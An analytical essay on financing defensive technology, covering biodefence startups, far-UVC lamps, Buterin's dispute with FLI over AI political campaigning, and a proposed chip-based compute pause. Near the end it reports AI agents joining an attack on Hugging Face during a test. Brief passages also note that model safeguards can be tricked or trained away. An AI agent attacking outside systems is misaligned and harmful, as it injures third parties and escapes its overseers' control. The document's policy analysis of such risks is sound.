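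A company that sells a lamp for more than it cost to make can use the profit to make more lamps, so it can grow without a donor's permission. It can offer engineers shares, which helps keep them when a large technology firm offers higher pay. It also has to find users. If customers stop renewing their subscriptions, the founders soon learn that the product isn't worth its price.

Teams that rely on donations are often fragile. In *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)*, Romanutti (2026) describes how the maintainers of libp2p, networking software used throughout Ethereum, appealed for help when their money ran short. Everyone depended on such software, but no company wanted to put itself at a disadvantage by being the one to pay for it. Romanutti, who works on funding at the Ethereum Foundation, adds that many teams look for new income only near the end of a grant, when they have the fewest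 options.

Investors can also provide large sums quickly. Valthos and Red Queen Bio, two American biodefence startups, together raised $66 million in about a year, more than three-quarters of the total value of the grants that Balvi and Kanro have disclosed since 2022.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

An investor's return depends on revenue, but the largest benefits of a defence go to people who never buy it. If a detector helps stop an outbreak in one city, people on other continents avoid an illness they never hear about. The company that made the detector couldn't bill them even if they were willing to pay, because nobody knows who would have caught the disease.

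Detectors also look like a waste of money in quiet years, and governments want them only after a disaster. A biodefence company may therefore be betting that a disaster will happen before its money runs out. If the chance of a major biological attack or outbreak is 5 percent a year and the company can last three years, the chance that one happens in that time is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. If a third of the companies still operating at that point then won large contracts, each would have had about a 1-in-20 chance of success at the start.

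A venture fund can accept those odds because it expects most of its companies to fail. The arrangement is poor for everyone else, because the company earns money only after the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent. Governments also tend to buy protection against the kind of attack that happened most recently. US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in the year after the anthrax letters of 2001. For much of the 2010s, nearly half of the national medical stockpile's budget went to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions.

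### What a company must earn

Under the terms of its def/acc programme, EF paid $125,000 for 8 percent of a company. Suppose later sales of shares to others dilute this to 4 percent, and that one company in twenty succeeds while the rest return nothing. If a successful company is worth V, the expected return on each investment is

(1/20) × 0.04 × V.

To break even, this must equal $125,000, so V must be $62.5 million. If buyers value the company at six times its yearly revenue, that revenue must be about $10.4 million.

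The calculation leaves out how many lives the company saves. An outbreak-warning service that saved a thousand people a year but earned $1 million would be worth $6 million. The investor would expect to get back $12,000, a loss of about 90 percent. The investor would break even on a program that filled in compliance forms and saved no lives if it earned $10.4 million.

The example leaves out several things that would raise the target. Investors want a profit. To triple their money in ten years, a return of about 12 percent a year, they would need a company worth $187.5 million with revenue of $31 million. EF also has to pay its staff and the participants' stipends. Six times revenue is a plausible price for a software company, but a lamp maker spends much of its revenue on parts, so a buyer would usually offer less.

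Other omitted factors make the target easier to reach. Failed companies sometimes return part of the money, and one very large success can cover the losses from a hundred failures. A drug company may buy a promising antibody before the antibody has earned any money. EF's second $125,000 increases its stake as well as its cost. Some investors accept a lower return because they want the defence to exist.

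### Who would buy each defence

The table sorts defences by their most likely buyer.

| Buyer | Defence | Company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Cybersecurity | HelmGuard | Customers may mainly want to satisfy an auditor |
| Health services and insurers | Drugs for patients at high risk | RQ Bio | The drugs may not reach everyone else |
| Governments | Outbreak detection, vaccines and treatments | Emergent BioSolutions; Valthos hopes to join it | Budgets rise and fall with politics |
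| Firms that must follow a rule | Screening of DNA orders | Aclid | The rule may lapse |
| Building owners | Clean air | Aerolamp | Most of the benefit goes to visitors |
| Nobody | Open vaccine designs, and trials that help every manufacturer | None | Only donors or taxpayers will pay |

Cybersecurity suits investors best, because a bank that buys it prevents its own losses. HelmGuard, which may have come from EF's def/acc cohort, claims revenue of at least $1 million, about a tenth of the break-even figure.

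Funding for influenza antibodies shows how much investors value an existing group of patients. RQ Bio, a London company unconnected with Red Queen Bio, raised $115m in June 2026 to develop a long-acting antibody that prevents influenza in vulnerable people, according to European Biotechnology's *RQ Bio raises $115m for long-acting flu antibody*. That single round was more than three times what Red Queen Bio has raised in total. Experience explains part of the difference, since RQ Bio's earlier work led to an approved Covid antibody, whose rights AstraZeneca holds, according to BioCentury's *RQ Bio raises $115M to advance long-acting antibody prophylaxis for flu* (2026). But RQ Bio's flu antibody is also meant for patients who need protection every winter, whereas a defence against a virus that does not exist yet has no patients to treat.

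Governments are the natural buyers of protection for a whole population, but they are unreliable. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes White House interest in biosecurity as "boom-and-bust" over nearly 30 years and six administrations. The White House's 2026 budget proposal would have cut more than a third from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop medical defences. Congress refused, but a startup that expected to sell to BARDA would have spent months not knowing whether its main customer could afford its product.

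A company can wait a long time for the government to buy a defensive product. Valion Bio's drug entolimod is meant to protect people exposed to high doses of radiation. Valion Bio (2026) puts total investment in the drug at over $140 million, including about $35.6 million from the US government. Researchers have given it to about 300 people and tested it in 42 primate studies. In July 2026 the company was still discussing the drug's possible inclusion in the national stockpile.

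Government rules can also create private buyers. Aclid raised $4 million for software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Its customers are DNA manufacturers, which had a strong reason to screen orders once a 2024 American policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened them. In 2025 a new administration ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, but none had appeared by early 2026. Harvard's Belfer Center wants to create a similar market for AI, in which government-licensed auditors would enforce biosecurity safeguards on the most capable models.

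Governments can pay directly for defences that nobody will buy. In October 2026 Britain committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab that will look for biological threats and speed up vaccine development. The lab will be an independent non-profit, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. OpenAI and Anthropic each promised another £100 million, in the form of credits and access to their models, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lab can't use these contributions to pay scientists. Focused research organizations are another option, if donors will fund them.

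### Valthos and Red Queen Bio

Valthos, a New York company, makes software that analyses biological sequences to identify threats and adapt existing medicines to them. The OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital invested a combined $30 million in the company in October 2025. OpenAI's share of that investment is not public.

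Valthos claims it could cut the time between identifying a threat and developing a response from months to hours, according to MedPath. This can only refer to designing a medicine, since testing and manufacturing take much longer, and Valthos plans to leave manufacturing and distribution to drug companies. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, used to work at Palantir, which built its early business on selling software to security agencies. She wants to sell to both officials and companies.

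Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI. Nikolai Eroshenko and Hannu Rajaniemi spun it out of their biotechnology company HelixNano in 2025, and OpenAI led its first round of $15 million. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had raised $36 million by September 2026 and planned its first clinical trials for 2027. It is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and wants to cover coronaviruses and relatives of Ebola and smallpox later.

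Red Queen's AI proposes antibodies, the laboratory makes and tests them, and the results improve the next designs. The company also gets data from a partner, AbTherx (2026), which breeds mice that make human antibodies. Eroshenko argues that patients need less of an antibody that binds more tightly to the virus, so a factory could protect more people with the same output. But tight binding does not guarantee that an antibody will stop infection, and the human trials have not started yet.

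Rajaniemi credits Buterin's d/acc as an inspiration but disagrees with it on two points. He doubts that anyone can build purely defensive capabilities first, because he thinks they have to grow out of general advances in AI. He also doubts that decentralization alone can keep defenders ahead. He instead proposes "defensive co-scaling", in which both the technology and the funding of defences grow as fast as AI does. Government budgets cannot grow that fast, so he hopes the companies and investors behind AI will pay. At the launch he admitted that he had not yet found a business model for this.

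OpenAI might benefit from investing in a biodefence startup even if its shares in the startup became worthless. A biological attack planned with one of its models could bring lawsuits, strict new laws and a loss of customers, so it has a private reason to prevent one that an ordinary investor lacks. Seetharaman (2025), in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, would consider investing in other startups that work on similar problems. AI developers have much less reason to pay for protection against natural outbreaks. They would also prefer to hear that their models are not very dangerous, which creates a conflict of interest when a company they part-own helps to assess the threat.

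TechInformed names two smaller investors in Red Queen that specialize in ventures with a public purpose: Halcyon Futures, a non-profit that backs new AI safety organizations, and Fifty Years, a venture firm. Neither these investors nor the accelerators for AI safety startups seem to have published totals for 2026, so it is hard to say whether specialist funding is growing as fast as OpenAI's.

### Aerolamp

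Aerolamp began selling far-UVC lamps in 2025 on a very small budget. One of its three founders, Vivian Belenky, does research at Columbia University, in one of the few laboratories that specialize in far-UVC. Another is an engineer who chairs the board of OSLUV, the non-profit behind the lamp's design. The third, Gurevich, wrote Aerolamp's appeal for donations, *make and sell far-UVC lamps for air disinfection* (2025), and argues there that it is easier to persuade a building's owner to buy something once than to get everyone to wear masks and take tests every day.

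Gurevich compares Aerolamp's price of $500 with $2,000 for other fixtures, and thinks mass production could bring it below $200. The lower the price, the smaller the share of the benefit an owner must receive to justify buying a lamp. Suppose a lamp lasts five years and prevents illness worth a total of $2,000 a year among the people who use the room. Leaving aside electricity and installation, a $2,000 lamp costs $400 a year, so an owner who considers only their own gains will buy it if they receive at least a fifth of the benefit. That share falls to 5 percent at $500 and 2 percent at $200. A price cut can therefore attract buyers who wouldn't be persuaded by appeals to the public good, provided they believe the lamp works.

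The founders' estimates of far-UVC's cost-effectiveness differ. Gurevich wrote that far-UVC might reduce transmission up to ten times as much per dollar as portable filters. Belenky compared how much clean air each device supplies in a small room and estimated that an Aerolamp was about twice as cost-effective as a good air purifier on a quiet setting, but no more cost-effective than one on a loud setting. One founder advises people to buy the purifier first.

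Aerolamp would be a poor investment by EF's break-even figure. It would have to sell about 21,000 lamps a year at $500 each, or 52,000 at $200. Organizers of a giveaway of 100 Aerolamps guessed that Americans buy only a few hundred far-UVC lamps of any kind each year.

Aerolamp's design also makes a monopoly impossible. OSHWA's *Open Luminaire* (2025) lists the licence for OSLUV's lamp, which lets anyone make and sell it but requires those who sell a modified version to publish their changes. If Aerolamp created a large market, competitors could copy its product and push down its profits, which would benefit the public at shareholders' expense. Not every part is open, though. Nukit, a rival that claims to have sold cheaper far-UVC devices for years, points out that Aerolamp's light source is a proprietary part from one manufacturer, Ushio.

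The company therefore relied on its founders' money, profits from 3D-printed kits, and a $50,000 grant. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced the grant, one of 42 chosen from 654 applications to the blog's programme. Gurevich is a friend of the blog's author and has evaluated applications for the programme, which disclosed this and brought in an outside funder to share the cost. Aerolamp wanted to hire a designer to turn the kit into a product that meets safety standards and can be mass-produced.

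Gurevich asked for up to $250,000 and thought development and testing would cost in the low six figures, so the $50,000 grant probably covers only part of the work. Still, it helped a company that already had customers prepare a cheaper product. Kleinwaks expected Aerolamp to become a non-profit. It has not had to so far, but it does not yet sell a mass-produced lamp.

### Ways to pay for the missing benefit

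A donor or government can promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, if it meets a stated standard. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion on these terms for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. For far-UVC, a donor could offer to buy 52,000 lamps at $200 each once a randomized trial shows that they prevent infections. This would give a company the $10.4 million of revenue in the break-even example, but for only one year. Investors pay six times revenue when they expect the revenue to continue, so a single order would add little more to the company's value than the profit on it. A promise spread over several years would add more. It would also suit open designs, because any manufacturer could fill the order and the company could be paid without holding a patent.

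Government contracts can bring in money earlier, while a product is still in development. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Red Queen Therapeutics Inc.'* reports that Red Queen Therapeutics, again unconnected with Red Queen Bio, had a US government contract in 2024 as well as $55 million from investors. But Romanutti says startups can't always justify contract work to investors, because it takes the company away from building its own product. A non-profit or an ordinary contractor may be better suited to it.

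Red Queen Bio has looked to catastrophe insurance for ideas. Preventing infections reduces insurers' claims, but a single insurer may gain too little to pay for a defence that benefits the whole industry. If a detection network costs $20 million a year and would save the industry $100 million, an insurer with a tenth of the market saves only $10 million and will not buy it. The insurers would have to pay jointly, or a regulator would have to make them. A severe pandemic also hits all their customers at once, which is why many policies exclude it.

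Red Queen Bio is a public-benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This protects directors who turn down a more profitable but less useful product, but it brings in no revenue. In Delaware, where most American startups register, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so the people the company was supposed to protect cannot.

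Funding the riskiest research with grants before bringing in investors has a clearer effect. If a grant-funded trial raised a company's chance of success from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, the value at which EF broke even would fall from $62.5 million to $15.6 million, and the revenue needed would fall to $2.6 million, which many more defensive companies could reach. PopVax has followed roughly this path, with grants from Balvi and the Gates Foundation and later an investment from Good Ventures. The approach works only if customers will buy the product after a successful trial.

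Grants can also help a project earn money from sales, without any investors. The Ethereum Foundation is trying this with Vyper, a programming language that Buterin conceived in 2016 for writing secure blockchain contracts. Vyper contracts hold more than $2.3 billion, so some of their owners may well pay for support and training. An adviser from the Ethereum Foundation's programme works with the team for a year to find such income. Vyper's developers have set up their own foundation for the research and plan to sell services through a separate company. This separation keeps investors from deciding what the researchers study. It is too early to know how much the company will earn.

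### How products move to other markets

A company that cannot sell enough of a defence will look for something else to sell. Suppose the same staff could earn $2 million a year from health agencies or $10 million from drug companies. If investors value the company at six times its annual revenue, choosing the drug companies would add $48 million to its value. Even investors who care about pandemics could prefer that choice, and the founders would gain from it too because they own shares.

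Biodefence companies are already preparing to enter other medical markets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* quotes Valthos as saying that its work "lays the groundwork for the adaptive, precision therapeutics of tomorrow", a far larger market than biodefence. While Valion waits for a government order for its radiation drug, it plans to study the drug in cancer care, starting with patients who have too few white blood cells. The Biotech Times' *Ethris secures €30M EIB loan to advance mRNA antiviral ETH47* (2026) reports that Ethris, in Munich, will use a loan backed by the European Union's fund for health emergencies to test its antiviral, which is based on interferon lambda, in people with asthma and chronic lung disease.

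Sales in another market can sustain a defensive product. Valion Bio (2026) says it has scaled up entolimod production 200-fold, and the same equipment could supply cancer wards or a stockpile. If Ethris's drug helps asthma patients, doctors will know its side effects and a factory will be making it before the next pandemic begins. But a trial in asthma patients does not show whether the drug would protect healthy people from a new virus, and Ethris would have little commercial reason to pay for a trial that did.

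The move does more harm when the new product has little in common with the old one. A company that switches from detecting outbreaks to designing cancer drugs may keep the same software, but it no longer needs samples from hospitals or staff who answer a health agency's calls at night. Nobody would notice the loss until an outbreak. A donor who pays for the early research can guard against this by asking for the right to license the defensive product to someone else if the company stops offering it. An investor might object, but the condition would cost the company little if it had already decided the product wasn't worth selling.

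## Whether to fund defences or political action on AI

In March 2026 Vitalik Buterin publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), to which he had given part of his SHIB tokens in 2021. FLI was by then campaigning for controls on AI, and Buterin thought such campaigns could end badly even when well intended.

Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes much of Buterin's post on X, in which he recalled that FLI had originally shown him a plan to address biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace and help people find out what is true. He had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its tokens, but it got about $500 million and later turned to political and cultural campaigning. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin said FLI had justified the change by citing progress towards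 AGI and the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

### What FLI did with the gift

FLI's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show that the $500 million figure fits FLI alone, although some reports, such as MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* (2026), credit it to FLI and CryptoRelief together. Contributions to FLI rose from under $500,000 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, of which Longterm Wiki attributes $665.8 million to Buterin. FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year. Subtracting the whole loss from Buterin's gift leaves about $542 million, close to FLI's year-end net assets of $537.1 million. CryptoRelief raised its $464 million separately.

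In mid-2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants programme. That was the most Buterin had expected the tokens to bring in, and less than 5 percent of what they actually brought in. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) lists the programme's aims as reducing existential risk directly, preventing events that destroy international cooperation, improving that cooperation, and developing positive visions of the future. "Shiba Inu Grants" would fund projects, and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" would fund students and researchers. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that 25 academics chose the first fellows, eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, from almost 100 applicants.

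The rest of the money is harder to trace. The table combines the tax returns with the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* and two yearly editions of its *Finances*.

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Grants within that spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | Not stated | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $22,000 | $379.0 million | $372.7 million | $11.6 million |
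| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $9.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | About half | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | Not stated | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | Not stated |

FLI lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, six times the size of its 2021 grants programme. That year it also gave $372.7 million to charities that its accounts do not name. Much of that money probably went to a related organization that holds it for FLI. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, but its own net assets at the end of 2023 would not have covered a month of its spending. It also reports that individual and new donors gave it only $85,000 in 2024 and that the endowment covered the rest of its costs, but its tax return for that year lists $21.1 million in contributions. The names of the 2022 recipients would show whether a related organization received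 the money.

FLI's accounts show its move into advocacy, though less clearly than Buterin's description does. Its spending on media and outreach rose from about $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025, but grants still made up more than half of its 2025 spending. The accounts do not show how many of those grants paid for campaigns. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts FLI's disclosed US lobbying spending at about $450,000 through March 2026.

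Its campaigns are much more visible than one would expect from those sums. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter drew more than 33,000 signatures, according to Longterm Wiki, but the AI companies did not pause. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) describes a later campaign, "Protect What's Human", which grew out of a private meeting of about 90 leaders from the American left and right. The campaign had $8 million of advertising and a declaration with more than 700 signatories.

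Buterin could object to FLI's decisions but not overrule them. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no role in those decisions, which its five directors make. CryptoRelief, by contrast, had sent $190 million back to him to spend on research.

### How Buterin thinks campaigns go wrong

Buterin fears that well-funded political action will "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". His main example is biosecurity. As he describes it, FLI mostly wants AI models and machines that make DNA to refuse dangerous requests. But people can trick a model with clever wording, or retrain it until it stops refusing. Retraining is easiest with an open model, which anyone can download and alter. A government that relied on refusals would therefore be tempted to ban open-source AI, and might then help one trusted company stay ahead of everyone else. Other countries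 and companies would have good reason to resist.

This is a strong argument against relying on safeguards alone, but they could still be valuable as one layer among several. If safeguards stop 80 percent of would-be attackers, and clean air and vaccines halve the harm the others do, only 10 percent of the original harm remains. However, the safeguards could fail all at once if someone published a way around them, whereas air cleaners would keep working. The later steps of Buterin's argument are less certain, since a government can require DNA manufacturers to check their orders without banning any AI model.

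He is on firmer ground when he says that political campaigns can backfire. Suppose a campaign has a 5 percent chance of producing a law that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a 2 percent chance of producing one that raises it by a fifth. The average effect is

0.05 × 10% − 0.02 × 20% = 0.1%,

a slight reduction in risk. If the chance of the bad law were 3 percent instead, the campaign would do more harm than good on average. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. A failed trial of germicidal lamps wastes money too, but it rarely leaves people in more danger than before.

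Buterin does not reject all political work. In the same post, he praised the "Pro-Human AI" declaration that FLI supports, apparently the one from its advertising campaign, as a good philosophical path forward. He agrees with its aim of keeping people in charge of AI but objects to some of the methods campaigners might use to achieve it.

### FLI's reply and the case for policy

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, replied by pointing to common ground, including support for secure chips and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. There is some evidence for this, since FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also leads the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is helping to verify Signal's encryption. Donors can fund such tools without taking sides.

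According to Buterin, FLI turned to politics because its opponents were already active in it. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on American elections), supports candidates who favour lighter rules for AI. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz among its donors. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's two founders, wrote the manifesto that prompted Buterin's 2023 essay. The firm and its founders supplied all $25 million the committee raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). FLI spent less than a quarter of that amount on media and outreach in all of 2025.

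FLI is no longer the main counterweight in elections. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million, whereas FLI takes no money from AI companies.

Public First Action collected a quarter of its total in ten days, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the super PAC's spending. This is some evidence for Buterin's view that big political money creates its own opposition, although here the industry's money provoked the reaction. FLI has also faced hostility. A New York Post article, discussed in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, attacked a network of AI safety donors and named FLI among the groups they fund. It quoted the head of Build American AI, a group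 that Axios links to Leading the Future. Such critics would probably oppose AI regulation even if FLI asked for it gently.

Political spending buys less influence per extra dollar when it prompts opponents to spend more. FLI's $8 million advertising campaign cost about seven times as much as the grant for the Nova Scotia trial of far-UVC lamps in care homes. A donor who wants a measurable result has good reason to prefer the trial. But if nobody had opposed the super PAC, its candidates might have blocked rules that would make AI developers pay for safety, and laboratory work cannot replace those rules.

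FLI also used a historical argument for policy when it announced its grants programme in 2021, pointing out that several countries had biological weapons programmes around 1970 and that international law now forbids them. No vaccine could have achieved as much at so little cost. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons, which had no system of inspections. Checking what a rival is doing with AI chips would also be hard, which is one reason both sides of the funding debate want hardware that outsiders can inspect.

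### If powerful AI is only a few years away

The strongest objection to d/acc funding, which Buterin raises in *d/acc*, is that there is no time to build good defences against everything if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three after that. In that case, he argues, governments also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He admits that his 2023 essay offered no specific way to do this.

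He had two doubts about the usual answer. First, laws tend to fit the technology of the moment. California's AI safety bill, SB-1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. Second, he thought that a military was the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt their own armed forces from any safety rule.

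His preferred measure is liability, which lets people sue for harm that AI causes. He would start with users because they decide what an AI system does. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for the companies that offer or develop the models. He then suggests making the owners of computers or laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment to cause a catastrophe. Hospitals, cloud companies and universities would have a reason to buy better security, so the rule would create paying customers for defensive technology.

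Liability is less useful against the worst catastrophes, because too little of society might survive to collect compensation and few defendants could pay it. It also does little to restrain armed forces, as Buterin concedes.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that stopped it from running without new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one country's or company's machines running while stopping those of its rivals. Consumer devices would be exempt.

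Buterin expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful, better chips and more efficient software must narrow the gap tenfold each year. At that pace, a 90 percent cut in computing power would set AI back by about one year and a 99 percent cut by about two. This matches the one to two years he hopes to gain.

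He calls both measures temporary stopgaps, and the value of a pause depends on how people use it. Suppose powerful AI has a 15 percent chance of arriving in any year, and a pause removes that chance for two years. A defence that needs three years would then have an 85 percent chance of being ready before the AI, up from 61 percent. For a defence that needs ten years, the chance would rise only from 20 to 27 percent.

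### The politics a hardware pause would need

Buterin's answer to the timing objection would require at least as much political action as anything FLI has asked for. Governments would have to make chip companies install the secure chip. They would also have to agree on three bodies that the United States and China both trusted, any one of which could stop the world's AI industry by withholding its signature. Inspectors would need access to data centres, including military ones.

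The law would have to come early. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, all new machines contain the chip, and the old ones stay in use. After n years, the share of computing power that the system can stop is

1 − 2^(−n).

It reaches 90 percent after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6. If the objection's three-year timeline is right, governments would have to pass the law almost immediately or find and convert the machines already in use.

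A system that stops unless people act can also stop by accident. If three bodies must each sign every week, the system needs 156 signatures a year. If each signature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving too late, the world's AI industry would shut down by mistake in about 14 percent of years. Companies would demand a grace period or automatic signing, and either would make a deliberate pause slower.

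Buterin's scheme avoids some of what he dislikes in other political proposals. It favours no company, leaves people free to run open models on their own computers, and limits all countries equally. He contrasts it with the idea that the United States should race ahead and then force China to accept limits. But the scheme would still concentrate great power in the three bodies that could together halt most of the world's computing.

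None of his disclosed grants pays for the campaign such a system would need. The secure hardware he funds could help provide the chip, but he has left the law and the treaty to others. FLI, which has policy staff and allies in both American parties, is one of the few organizations that could work on them.

### The breach at Hugging Face and the calls to slow down

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. FLI called an incident at OpenAI, almost certainly this one, "the most urgent warning shot yet" in its August newsletter.

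The breach supports Buterin's decision to put most of his recent money into cyber defence. It also supports his complaint about badly aimed laws. SB-1047 would have required safety tests before a company released a model, but these agents did their damage during a test. A hardware switch would apply before and after release.

But the breach also shows the limits of securing one system at a time. Agents can try many targets and need only one to be vulnerable. If 1 organization in 100 has a flaw that the agents can exploit, trying 300 gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Defenders would have to fix most of those flaws before the next attack. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents would need to work at only a few companies. This favours policy as long as few companies can build such agents.

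People inside the industry also began asking for restraint. The August newsletter reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies wanted an option to slow down. In September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. FLI had asked for a pause three years earlier without success, but now that people in the industry are also asking for restraint, political action no longer looks hopeless.

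Buterin's warning also applies here. If the leading companies help decide how fast everyone may develop AI, they can set limits that hurt smaller rivals and open-source developers more than themselves. Outside evaluators would lower that risk if they published enough for rivals and the public to check the reasons for each limit.

### What would change each side's mind

The dispute over biosecurity depends partly on how well AI safeguards work, which independent testers could measure. They could record how long skilled people take to get dangerous help from a protected model, and how many less skilled people ever manage it. If most amateurs fail for months, Buterin's word "fragile" is too strong. If anyone can remove the safeguards in an afternoon, FLI should put more of its biosecurity money into clean air and early detection.

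Judging laws would require evidence of what happened after they passed. FLI's newsletters describe a 2026 Illinois bill as America's strongest on AI safety. Buterin would have reason to reconsider if such a law made developers fix serious faults without driving out open-source projects. If courts or lobbyists greatly weakened it, or if it mainly protected large companies, FLI would have to explain why the next campaign would go better.

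The case for funding defences depends on whether they work outside the laboratory and spread fast enough. A clear benefit in the Nova Scotia trial would strengthen Buterin's case, especially if care homes then bought lamps without a donor's help. If the lamps worked but almost nobody installed them, the next donation should probably go towards changing building codes.

Both sides could test the hardware pause on a small scale. A donor could pay a few data centres in rival countries to install the secure chips, invite engineers to try to bypass them, and practise a shutdown. A treaty could not rely on the chips if the engineers succeeded, but if they failed, diplomats would have a working system to negotiate over.
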